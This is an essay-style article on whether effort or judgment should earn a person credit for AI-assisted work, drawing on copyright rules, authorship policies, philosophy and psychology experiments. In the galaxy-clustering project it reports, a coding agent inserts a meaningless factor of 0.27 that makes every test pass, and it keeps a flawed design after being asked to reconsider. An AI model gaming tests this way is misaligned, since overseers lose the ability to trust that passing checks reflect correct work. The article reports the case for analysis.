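# Effort and judgment as criteria for crediting human contribution in AI-assisted work

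## What it means to credit a person for AI-assisted work

Credit for AI-assisted work is the recognition an institution gives a person for something they produced with an artificial intelligence system. For example, a copyright office registers someone as the author of a picture, a patent office names an inventor, a journal prints a byline, and a court may treat an official as the one who really decided a case. These institutions could once assume that whoever delivered a text or image had made most of the choices in it. That assumption no longer holds because AI systems now produce text, images and computer code on request, so institutions must decide how much a person has to contribute and what kind of contribution counts.

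The older idea of an author combined several grounds for credit. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) links the legal origins of authorship in English common law to the Romantic image of a sole creator, in which the author's own labor and the originality of the text both mattered. Journalism and science added responsibility for what the text claims. When one person did all the writing, there was little reason to separate these grounds. When AI does some of the work, a person can meet one without meeting the others, and two kinds of standard compete. An effort-based criterion credits a person for the time, labor, attempts or money they put into a work. A judgment-based criterion credits a person for decisions, made for reasons they understand, that changed the result or could have changed it.

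### Ana and Ben

Ana wants a picture for a book cover. She enters 600 prompts into an image generator over a weekend and keeps the last image. Ben works for a city water utility and needs a 2,000-word report on why water losses rose last year. He writes one brief for a language model, which returns a draft that attributes the rise to old pipes. Ben rejects the draft because the utility changed its meters that year, and most of the rise comes from the new way of measuring. The model writes a second draft with this explanation, and Ben reads it for ten minutes and accepts it.

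Who shaped the result? Measured by effort, Ana has by far the better claim to her picture, and Ben has hardly any claim to his report. Measured by judgment, Ben's claim is good, since one decision of his replaced the main point of the report and he can say why he made it. About Ana, the facts given so far settle very little. She may have turned down 599 images for reasons and rewritten the prompt each time to match, or she may have stopped because it was Sunday night. The count is 600 either way. (It is a realistic count, too: one American copyright dispute concerns an image whose maker reported at least 624 prompts.)

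Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, draws nearly the same contrast. One person prompts and regenerates many times and makes the final selection, but works mostly within the possibilities the system offers. Another hands over most of the execution but decides the theme, standards and direction throughout. Cao concludes that neither the amount of manual work nor the final choice can determine authorship. Ana's picture could also have no author, since some philosophers, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), regard the outputs of generative AI as authorless works.

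Ordinary opinion does not fit either criterion neatly. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company to imagine writing a text with a partner, either an AI system or a colleague. They divided the authorship on a seven-point scale, coded from −3 (all credit to oneself) to +3 (all credit to the partner). Partners who contributed content, such as new ideas, earned more credit than partners who polished the form, with averages of −1.03 and −1.94. That fits a judgment-based criterion fairly well, but credit also rose with the amount of text the partner wrote. An AI that wrote the complete text on request averaged 1.85, in the range where the AI is the primary author and the human gets an acknowledgment.

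Ben's score would fall there. But none of the scenarios included a person rejecting a draft and explaining why, so it is hard to tell how much his one rejection would have changed the score.

### Prompts and agents

A prompt is the input a person gives an AI system, usually in words, to describe the output they want, and it leaves a great deal unspecified. For its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, the U.S. Copyright Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added about two dozen words on lighting and style. The system had to supply the cat's breed, coloring and pose, and it also included an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper.

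When the officials ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat, because generators build chance into the process. An image generator such as Midjourney starts from random visual noise, which is set by a number called the seed. A new seed gives a different picture even if the prompt is unchanged, though a user can repeat the prompt with the same seed to get a nearly identical one. Language models also vary, because they usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely ones. So some of the difference between Ana's first image and her last comes from her changes to the wording, and some comes from chance.

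An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds, without a new prompt for each step. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for contributors to the core of that operating system, lists what an agent looking for bugs should do: locate the fault, reproduce it, write a fix, build and test the fix, and record it with an explanation. The agent must then stop so that a human can review the result and decide whether to send it. Agents make the number of prompts nearly useless as a measure of anything, because one sentence from a person can start hours of machine work, and Ana could have told an agent to enter the 600 prompts for her.

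Ben's situation has a real counterpart in *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026), which describes how a physicist supervised a coding agent that built about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days. The agent spent 33 of those sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. When the physicist told the agent in general terms to reconsider the design, it reaffirmed the design and kept adjusting. The physicist then named the missing idea, that a certain damping effect depends on the angle to the line of sight. The agent rebuilt the program in one session, and errors fell from 8 to 86 percent down to between 1 and 2 percent.

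Later, the agent inserted a factor of 0.27 that made every test pass. The physicist asked what the number represented in the theory. It had no meaning there, and it was replaced with three lines of correct code.

Nguyen argues that credit should follow "irreplaceability, not volume". The two prompts about the design illustrate this, since they took about the same effort but only the one that gave a reason from physics changed the program. However, this is only one project, and Nguyen both supervised it and assigned the credit. The development log did not record who had proposed each fix, so the division of credit rests partly on memory. Irreplaceability also depends on the agent's ability. If a better agent had found the damping effect unaided, the physicist's insight would have been just as good but would have earned less credit by this measure.

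### Effort, judgment, control and accountability

Besides effort and judgment, law and professional rules often base credit on control over expression and accountability. Control over expression, the copyright test, means that the person rather than the machine determined the work's concrete words, shapes or sounds. Accountability means being the person who must explain, defend and correct a work or decision. Small changes to the story of Ana and Ben show that a person can meet some of these four criteria without the others, though people often talk as if they always occur together.

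Suppose Ana pastes the same prompt 600 times without looking at the results, stops when her monthly allowance runs out, and posts the last picture anonymously. Her only contribution is effort. Researchers who study how people correct machine translations measure time spent, editing operations and mental load as separate aspects of effort. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports that they consistently find the amount of changed text to be an imperfect guide to effort. A tiny edit may take more thought than a long, mechanical one.

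As an example of judgment alone, suppose Ben walks past a colleague's desk, sees the first draft on the screen, says the claim about pipes must be wrong because the meters changed last year, and walks on. The colleague has the model rewrite the report and signs it. Ben spent half a minute, wrote none of the words and will never have to answer for them, yet he settled what the report says. His remark fits the definition of creative contribution in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, which covers the ideas, decisions and judgments through which a human or an AI shapes what the work becomes. The phrase "or could have changed it" in the definition of a judgment-based criterion also covers Ben's acceptance of the second draft in the original story, provided he would have rejected that draft too had it been wrong. Such an acceptance is much harder to verify than a rejection,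 because it leaves the text unchanged.

A person can control the expression in a work with almost no effort or judgment. Suppose Ana doodles a cat in ten seconds while on the phone, and a friend scans it, removes the smudges with an AI tool and uploads it without her name. Ana drew every line, but she made almost no effort and could give no reason for any of them. In the original story, she works hard but has much less control. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that copyright does not extend to material where a human lacks sufficient control over the expressive elements, and that prompts alone do not provide that control with current technology. Ben's brief would not make him the author of the report's sentences either.

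Signing a report is enough to make someone accountable for it. If Ben's manager signs the report without reading it, she must defend it before the city council and correct it if it is wrong, even though she did none of the work and made no decisions about its content.

### What credit is for

Which of these should count depends on the purpose of the credit. Sometimes credit rewards people or gives them ownership. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) states the standard view that a researcher without credit cannot secure appointments, promotions or funding. Credit also shows whose competence a work relies on, so that a reader of Ben's report knows whom to trust on meters and whom to hire. It also establishes who is responsible for the work when something goes wrong.

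Effort is most appealing as a reason to reward someone, because it seems unfair to pay nothing for a weekend's labor. Before AI, it was also tolerable evidence of competence, since someone who had spent three weeks writing about water pipes usually knew something about them. Ana's 600 prompts show patience, and perhaps taste, but they give a client little evidence of whether she can design a second cover to order.

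Rewarding visible effort can even make credit less informative. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) discusses interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to tell colleagues because it might be seen as laziness or weak editorial rigor. A journalist may have checked every source and stand behind every line, yet still lose credit by being honest about using AI. Journalists then have good reason to hide their AI use, and when they do, nobody can tell whose skill produced the work.

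Judgment is better evidence of competence than effort, and the discussion forum LessWrong has a rule based on a similar criterion. In March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site told authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks, even if a person had edited it afterwards, because readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author rereads it and finds that they are not, the byline has misled the reader, no matter how long the author spent editing the post.

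Judgment alone can be too narrow a basis for reward. In *A responsible authorship culture is needed and it is a collective responsibility*, Kiermer, Bibbins-Domingo and Skipper (2026) object that a tradition of rewarding only "intellectual contributions" often leaves out people who do critical work on data, code and methods. Some of that work surely involves judgment that outsiders fail to notice, but some of it is long, careful labor without which the research would fail.

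Neither effort nor judgment alone determines who must answer for a work. In the version where Ben walks past the desk, he makes the decisive judgment but has no duty to correct anything. Software projects therefore tend to assign responsibility directly. Only a human may add the line that certifies a contribution to the Linux kernel, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution, however much of the code an AI wrote. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, requires one human to start each proposed change, understand all of it and be ready to discuss it.

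Not everyone accepts that reward and responsibility can be separated in this way. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) argues that in research "the two are inseparable". An honorary author who did none of the work cannot answer for it and so deserves no credit, while a ghostwriter whose name stays hidden escapes the questions that a contributor ought to face. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), likewise requires authors both to contribute substantially and to agree to be accountable. The rules exclude chatbots because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy.

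This rule is persuasive for scientific bylines, since a byline has to serve all the purposes at once. But it describes how credit ought to work, and practice often differs. Cao points to other researchers' observation that people readily blame the human user for harm that an AI output causes, but give the system part of the praise when the output is good.

### Making and checking

The discussion so far concerns the credit question, which is whether a person made the work. Many institutions need to answer the oversight question, which is whether a person really checked it. Human oversight is a person's examination of an AI system's output with the power and ability to change or stop it. It does not require the person to have made anything. For example, a bank employee who reviews an AI system's loan decisions has no claim to be their author, but the applicants need that employee to notice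 when a decision is wrong.

In one of Ye's examples, a peer reviewer uses a language model to generate objections to a paper and submits them. If the reviewer has assessed each objection independently, agrees with it and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper, Ye considers this potentially acceptable, even though the reviewer did not think of the objections. If the reviewer cannot evaluate them, nobody has checked the criticism, and neither the reviewer's name on the form nor a precise statement of who did what would help. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) likewise argues that in research generally, a contribution statement marks the division of labor, but someone must also be able to explain how they checked, modified or rejected what the system produced, and must have the authority to change the judgment when new evidence appears.

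LessWrong's earlier rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, suggested that anyone using AI for writing assistance spend at least one minute per 50 words. Ben's 2,000-word report would call for at least forty minutes, and he spent ten. This is a weak objection to crediting him for the central claim, because he supplied the decisive correction, however long it took. But it raises serious doubt about his oversight, since ten minutes is enough to read the report once at an ordinary pace and hardly enough to check its figures.

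Spending the full forty minutes would not prove that Ben had checked them either. Even a reviewer with plenty of time can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. Ben's rejection of the first draft is good evidence that he can catch an error about meters, but much weaker evidence that he checked the second draft, which matched his own view.

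## Effort as a ground for credit

Ana spent a weekend prompting an AI for a picture, and her effort seems to deserve some credit. There are at least four arguments for this. Her labor might make the picture hers. The picture might be an achievement because it was hard to get. The hours might be evidence that she cared about the result, or they might be the only part of her contribution that others can check. These arguments support different kinds of credit, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

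### Labor and ownership

The oldest argument comes from John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke's premise is that each person owns their own body and therefore their labor. Someone who works on a thing that nobody owns, for example by gathering acorns in a wood, mixes their labor with it. Nobody else can then take the acorns without also taking that labor, so the gatherer owns them, provided that enough equally good acorns remain for others.

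Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks why mixing labor with a thing should make it one's own. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I mix something I own with something I don't, and it seems that I have lost my juice rather than gained the sea. A natural reply is that labor earns ownership only when it makes the thing more valuable. But then hours of work are not enough to establish ownership. Ana's 600 prompts may have improved the picture a great deal or not at all, and much of its value comes from the image generator, which, unlike an unowned wood, was built by a company and trained on pictures other people made.

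Locke also gives less support to counting hours than one might expect. The acorns belong to the gatherer as soon as they are picked, and carrying them home and boiling them adds nothing to the claim. By that reasoning, 600 prompts give no stronger claim than one. Locke also counts "the turfs my servant has cut" as the master's property. If a servant's labor can count as the master's, a user could claim an AI system's output in the same way, without any effort.

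Many people follow something like Locke's rule that labor creates ownership. *Ideas are cheap* (Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which adults, and children as young as three, gave a piece of modeling clay to whoever had made something new from it, even though the clay had belonged to someone else. This goes further than Locke, whose argument covers only unowned things. American copyright law, however, rejects "sweat of the brow", or effort alone, as a ground for protection.

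### Achievement and difficulty

For most people, running a marathon is an achievement and tying a shoe is not. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) attributes the difference to difficulty. On this account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person competently causes, and a process is difficult if it demands a lot of effort. If we add the premise that credit for a work is credit for an achievement, a work that took no effort earns no credit.

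John Danaher and Sven Nyholm apply this kind of reasoning to the workplace in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). They argue that as machines take over the difficult parts of a job, the work still produces good results, but humans can no longer claim credit for many of them as achievements. People may notice this loss themselves. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, an experiment with 225 university students, those who used ChatGPT for a creative writing task produced more creative texts with less effort than the control group, but they valued and enjoyed the task less.

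The added premise is the weak point. A doctor who recognizes a rare disease at a glance deserves credit for the diagnosis, even though it took no effort. The diagnosis would be difficult for most people, but crediting the doctor for that reason makes difficulty the criterion instead of effort. Extra difficulty also doesn't always bring extra credit. Ana could make her weekend's work much harder by typing every prompt with one hand, but her client would not owe her more for the cover.

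Bradford's account also requires competence, which involves understanding how one's actions lead to the product. The version of Ana who pastes the same prompt 600 times without looking fails this requirement, however tired she gets. So even a theory centered on difficulty requires something close to judgment as well as effort.

### Effort as a signal of care

A reader can't see whether a writer cared about getting something right, but may be able to see how much effort the writer made. Economists call such effort a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence developed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose credit is worth *R* to a person. The burden of making the effort is *a* for someone who cares, who would have done much of it anyway, and a larger amount *b* for someone who doesn't. If *a* < *R* < *b*, only people who care will make the effort, so an observer who sees it can infer that they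 care.

The inference fails if both costs fall below *R*, because then everyone sends the signal. AI does this to many traditional signs of care. A long, detailed letter of condolence used to take an evening, but a language model can now write one in seconds for a sender who feels nothing. Similarly, Ana's prompt count no longer signals care if an agent can enter 600 prompts. Effort that AI has not reduced still works as a signal. For example, Ana could spend an afternoon with the book's author, asking what the story is about.

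Even when effort does signal care, it is limited evidence, because a reviewer may care a great deal and still miss the error. The effort needed to show care can also differ between people for reasons unrelated to how much they care. In the experiment with students, ChatGPT made writing easier, particularly for non-native speakers of English. A rule that credits only unaided effort would therefore require those students to work harder than their classmates to show the same amount of care.

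### What outsiders can count

Someone who believes that judgment matters most could still use effort as the criterion for practical reasons. An institution has to decide on evidence it can check. It can't observe a person's reasons, and the person can make up better ones afterwards, whereas hours, prompts and drafts can be recorded. So the institution should count these records, assuming that people who put in more work usually made more of the decisions.

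This makes effort a proxy, useful only as long as it stays correlated with what it stands for. Once people know that an office rewards prompts, they have a reason to produce more of them, and an agent can supply any number. Counts of edits have a similar weakness. Judgment is also less hidden than the argument implies. Ben's rejection of the first draft left a trace too, and anyone who doubts his reason can ask him about the meters. Asking him takes longer than reading a number off a log, and an office with thousands of applications may not have the time.

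Burgmer and colleagues suggest that visibility affects ordinary opinion in the same way. People can watch someone paint but can't watch someone have an idea, so they may overlook the effort that went into the idea. If so, people prefer labor partly because it is easier to see.

### How people assign credit

In psychology, the effort heuristic is the habit of using effort as evidence of quality. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments on it. In the first, participants liked a poem more, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. In the second, everyone saw the same two abstract paintings. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the opposite. Each group tended to prefer the painting that had supposedly taken longer, and self-described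 art experts did so as much as novices. The third used pictures of medieval armor said to have taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours, and the stated hours influenced participants' judgments more when the picture was blurry.

The evidence has become less clear since then. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. They replicated the result for the paintings but not the one for the poem, and a revised second attempt gave mixed results. The heuristic also depends on what people have in mind at the time. In *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008), participants drew different conclusions from the same information about effort depending on whether they had just encountered the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent.

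These experiments concern the quality of a work, whereas Burgmer and colleagues asked who should get it, in seven studies with 1,463 participants. Their scenarios set effort against judgment. In the simplest one, Sally thinks of a picture and tells Anna how to make it, Anna makes it, and they fight over who may take it home. Of 142 adults, 72 percent gave the picture to Anna. Professional judges in Germany also favored the person who did the work, though six-year-olds in an earlier study had favored the person with the idea. The size of the preference varied with the kind of work. When participants divided the profits from a sale, a painter who carried out someone else's idea received 73 percent on average, but a screenwriter who worked from someone else's story received 51 percent.

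One of the seven studies varied the hours each person worked. When the painter worked for 26 hours and the person with the idea for 4, the painter got 57 percent of the money. When the hours were reversed, the painter got just under 50 percent. Effort therefore affected the division, but hours alone did not determine it, since 26 hours of thinking brought about the same share as 4 hours of painting. Participants seem to have given physical making some credit of its own.

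A person who prompts an AI system is in a position similar to Sally's, but the survey by He and colleagues suggests that people don't simply credit the machine and neglect the user. In the survey, 77 participants had an AI partner and 78 had a human colleague, and the AI usually received less credit for the same contribution. A colleague who wrote the complete text on request averaged 2.47 on the scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.85 for the AI. For writing half the text, the averages were −0.16 for the colleague and −0.67 for the AI. The difference was not significant for adding new ideas or for turning the participant's notes into a coherent text.

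Effort may explain some of this gap. Several participants gave human effort as a reason for their answers, and nobody mentioned the AI's effort. One wrote that it "comes down to the effort that was put in by the human". Participants also considered the amount of writing more important when the partner was human (4.24 on a five-point scale, against 3.87 for an AI). But they also favored the human because a person starts the work, decides whether to publish it and answers questions about it later. And they rated the type of contribution as more important than the amount for both kinds of partner, which is hard to explain by effort alone.

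Because the scale divides a fixed amount of credit, whatever the AI loses goes to the human. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, avoided this by asking about the two separately. Their 602 participants read about a person who wrote a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help from either a human or an AI. The degree of help affected how far participants saw the person as the novel's author and creator and as responsible for it, but whether the helper was a human or an AI did not. The AI assistant, however, received less credit than a human assistant who gave the same help. The credit that participants withheld from the AI therefore went to nobody, much as Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap would lead one to expect.

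The novel study does not favor an effort-based criterion over a judgment-based one, because both predict its result. A novelist with less help does more of the work and also makes more of the decisions.

### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* that AI affects credit and blame differently because the two have different requirements. Recklessness or negligence is enough to make a person blameworthy for a bad result, but to deserve credit for a good one, they must have contributed something, such as effort or talent. Generative AI reduces the effort and skill that a good result requires, so it makes credit harder to earn, but it does not excuse negligence. A user who publishes a text without checking it can therefore bear full blame if the text does harm and get only partial credit if it helps people.

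Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. The post is either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Robin writes it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalized model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. Participants then rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how ratings for using the standard model differed from ratings for writing by hand. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the data on handwritten posts.

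| Country | Change in credit for a useful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Credit fell in all three countries, but blame did not fall significantly in any of them. Blame rose in Britain, which the theory had not predicted. Robin received more blame than credit in every condition, but this is weaker evidence for an effect of AI, because it was true of the handwritten post too and 70 points of blame may not mean the same as 70 points of credit.

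Some participants explained their low ratings by Robin's lack of effort, others by a lack of creativity. The results for the personalized model complicate the effort explanation. Robin earned about as much credit for using it as for writing by hand, although producing the post was no harder than with the standard model. Perhaps participants were crediting Robin for the earlier work of training the model, or regarded the text as more truly Robin's. Earp and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

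The asymmetry does not depend on AI. In the last study by Burgmer and colleagues, Jesse chooses a recipe and Alex cooks it for their friend Sam. If Sam loved the meal, participants praised Alex more than Jesse (6.15 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). If Sam hated it, they blamed Jesse more (4.22 against 3.65). The more effort participants thought Alex had made, the more they favored Alex in giving praise, but perceived effort had no such relation to blame. A disappointing dinner is a mild failure, and Sam's dislike may have suggested to participants that Jesse had chosen the wrong recipe. Still, a person who prompts an AI system is in Jesse's position, which is a disadvantage whether the result is good or bad.

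### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Readers can reduce a person's credit for using AI only if they know about it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a clear "AI penalty" in how people perceive communication, whether AI had created all of it or only assisted. The effect on the writer's reputation matters most for credit. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) tested this effect by disclosing different levels of AI involvement to 261 participants and measuring how their view of the author changed.

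This may be consistent with the novel study, in which the author lost no more credit for help from an AI than for help from a human. The two findings may concern different things, since a reader can accept that a message is someone's own work and still think less of it, or of them, for having used AI. The comparison also matters, because people could penalize AI help relative to unaided writing and penalize human help just as much. In fact, Formosa and colleagues' participants thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help.

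People expect a penalty, whatever its cause, and act on that expectation. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes software developers at the company who were supposed to tag code they had written with an AI assistant's help. Like the journalists in the interviews Ye discusses, they were reluctant to do it, and some said they would be embarrassed if their peers knew.

### From perception to justification

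These findings show that people often treat effort as if it should count, but they don't show that it should. In the experiment with the two paintings, participants tended to prefer whichever painting was said to have taken longer, even when the stated hours were swapped. If they were judging the quality of what was on the canvas, at least some of them were wrong. One can reply that people may reasonably value a painting for its history, including the work that went into it. That view is respectable, but defending it requires an argument like Bradford's rather than survey results.

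Institutions also have no single popular opinion to adopt. Six-year-olds favored ideas, while adults favored labor. Personalizing the model raised Robin's credit significantly in three countries but not in China, and reminding people that art takes talent changed what they inferred from effort. Even a stable and universal opinion could be unfair. If everyone gives less credit to people who admit using AI, they may do so only because they assume those people were lazy, which may be false in a particular case.

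The findings can still help people who design rules predict which ones others will resent or quietly ignore, as the developers did with their tags. Perception can also matter morally when people rely on it. If readers take a handwritten card as a sign that the sender spent time on it, a sender who used a machine to produce the handwriting has misled them, even if every word is sincere. Effort counts in such a case because the sender has created an expectation of it, and this reason applies only where such an expectation exists.

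### Judging as a kind of effort

A defender of effort might object to the whole contrast. Deciding what a report should say, reading the draft and finding its mistakes are all hard work, so a criterion that rewards judgment already rewards effort. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives this idea a mathematical form. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* decisions and defines human effort *H* as the work of specifying what one wants, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into parts the AI can handle. A fraction ν of the decisions are novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants and has to be told. With *c*ᵥ, *c*꜀ and *c*ₔ for the average cost per decision of checking, correcting and dividing, the total is

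*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*ₔ) × *E*.

Suppose Ben's report contains 200 decisions and a tenth of them are novel. In Liang's simulations, specifying a novel decision takes 1 unit of effort and checking any decision takes 0.05. Ben would spend 20 units on specifying and 10 on checking, before any corrections, and a report twice as long would take twice as much effort. A better AI system reduces the effort per decision. In one pair of simulations where 30 percent of the decisions were novel, a more capable system that caught most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

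If this is roughly right, AI might bring the two criteria closer together. Once the machine does the typing and formatting, most of the remaining human work is deciding and checking, and an hour of that may be better evidence of judgment than an hour of writing was before. However, Liang acknowledges that the proportionality follows from assumptions, one of which is that the decisions are largely independent. When they are not, a single instruction can settle many decisions. Ben's remark about the meters did this, as did the prompt that named the missing physics in Nguyen's galaxy project. So the two criteria can give different results when much more depends on some decisions than on others.

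A person who already knows the answer can also exercise judgment with little effort. During a libel trial in 1878, a lawyer asked the painter James McNeill Whistler whether he charged 200 guineas for two days' work. Whistler replied that he charged it for the knowledge of a lifetime. One could keep effort as the criterion by counting that lifetime, as participants may have done when they credited Robin for a model trained on Robin's old writing. But then the hours spent on the work itself no longer matter, and a lifetime of effort that taught the painter nothing would count just as much. The client pays for what Whistler learned, which appears in the choices he makes on the canvas.

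The opposite case is a lot of effort but no judgment, as when Ana pastes the same prompt all weekend. A less obvious example is a reviewer who makes a sincere and tiring effort to read every line of a technical report but doesn't know enough to recognize an error, so the review could not have changed the result.

The one firm connection between effort and judgment is that checking takes time. In Liang's model, a person verifying an output without automated tests must inspect at least some fraction of it, so the minimum amount of inspection grows with the output's length. If Ben had approved his report after four seconds, we could be sure that he had not assessed it, but we can conclude much less from the ten minutes he actually took.

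## Judgment as a ground for credit

If ten minutes of reading can't show whether Ben assessed his report, it helps to know what assessing it would have involved. "Judgment" covers several kinds of decision, and a person can make some and leave the rest to an AI system.

### Kinds of judgment

Ben's manager probably set the aim of the report, which was to explain why water losses rose. Ben set a standard of success when he decided that an acceptable explanation had to take account of the new meters. He rejected the first draft because it failed this standard, and he redirected the model by telling it what to explain instead. Rejecting and redirecting often go together, but Ana can reject an image without redirecting the model, by pressing a button for another one with no idea of what should change. Ana selected one image out of 600, whereas Ben never had two drafts to choose between. Ben endorsed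 the second draft when he accepted it as correct and was ready to defend it.

The standard of success guides most later decisions, and the AI can end up setting it without anyone noticing. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analyzed 638 real conversations in which people worked with language models on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They divided each goal into small requirements that a result could meet or fail, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and traced who introduced each one. The models did only 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping overall, but they contributed a larger share of the specific requirements. In a separate simulation, with an AI playing the user, vague instructions raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31 to 70 percent. Someone who writes a vague brief may therefore let the AI decide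 what a good answer is.

In *Who Shaped What?*, 11 of the 20 people who edited images with an AI tool distinguished deciding on a change from deciding how it looked. One asked for zombies but had no particular kind of zombie in mind. Another had the idea of adding water to a picture, but disliked the style of water the AI produced and felt that the result was less their own.

Philosophers have proposed other ways of dividing judgment. Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, discusses Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues's proposal to treat an AI-assisted author as a skilled curator with four virtues: dialogical, evaluative, integrative and architectural. Mollema replies that we still need reasons to adopt this concept of authorship over others. A list of decisions has the same limitation, since we can use it to identify what a person may have done but not to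 determine whether they deserve any credit for it.

### A counterfactual test

To tell whether a person's decision meets a judgment-based criterion, an assessor can ask whether a different judgment would have changed the result, and whether the person would have judged differently if their stated reason had not held.

Ben passes the first part easily, because the report would have blamed old pipes if he had accepted the first draft. For the second part, suppose the utility had never changed its meters. If Ben would then have accepted the draft, the meters were his reason for rejecting it. But if he is in charge of maintaining the pipes and would have rejected any draft that blamed them, the meters are an excuse, even though what he says about them is true.

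The case in which Ana stopped because it was Sunday night shows why the test needs both parts. Her decision affected the result, since she would have kept a different image if she had stopped an hour earlier. But her reason had nothing to do with the picture, so stopping earns her no credit for how it looks.

For an endorsement, the question is whether Ben would have rejected the second draft if it had contained a serious mistake.

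The test can miss a contribution that someone else would otherwise have made. Suppose Ben's manager also knew about the meters and would have corrected the report if Ben hadn't. The final report would have been the same either way, but Ben still made the correction. Philosophers call this preemption, and the simplest remedy is to ask what the draft would have looked like when it left Ben's desk if he hadn't corrected it. The test also doesn't distinguish good judgment from bad. If Ben had been wrong about the meters, his decision would have shaped the report just as much, and he would deserve blame for it.

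### Meaningful human control

The idea that control depends on reasons also appears in a debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted weapons that choose their own targets to remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They argued that a person's presence is not enough, since they might only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

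Both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in the street who needs help, recognize the reason to go out, and still be unable to go, because their decision process doesn't respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decision processes that include machines.

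The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behavior would change if either did. The condition comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. The classifier had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The version of Ben who protects his pipes is much like this classifier, because he gives the right answer this time but is responding to the wrong thing.

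The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The same thing can happen in an office if a software company knows that its model makes up explanations, but the manager who signs the reports believes that it looks them up.

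This account supports crediting people like Ben, who work through a machine, because a person can have control without carrying out each step or even being nearby. However, it was designed to settle responsibility for harm, and it is too broad to settle credit. The reasons a system tracks may belong to its designers or to lawmakers rather than its user, so Ana's picture could be under meaningful human control without being under hers. To credit Ana, we have to show that the picture responded to her reasons.

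### A cat in boots

Cao argues that the tracking condition needs revision before it can apply to creative work, where the reasons to be tracked may not exist at the start. A commander should know what counts as a legitimate target before launching a weapon, but a painter or writer often doesn't know what they want until they have seen a few attempts.

Cao's example is a user who enters "generate a cat in boots" and gets a picture of exactly that. Cao considers this a very poor kind of tracking, even though the system seems to have tracked the request perfectly. The user can then change the prompt, adjust the settings and choose among many candidates without leaving the range of pictures that the system makes easy to produce. In that case, the system's default style may be shaping the user's taste more than the user's reasons are shaping the picture.

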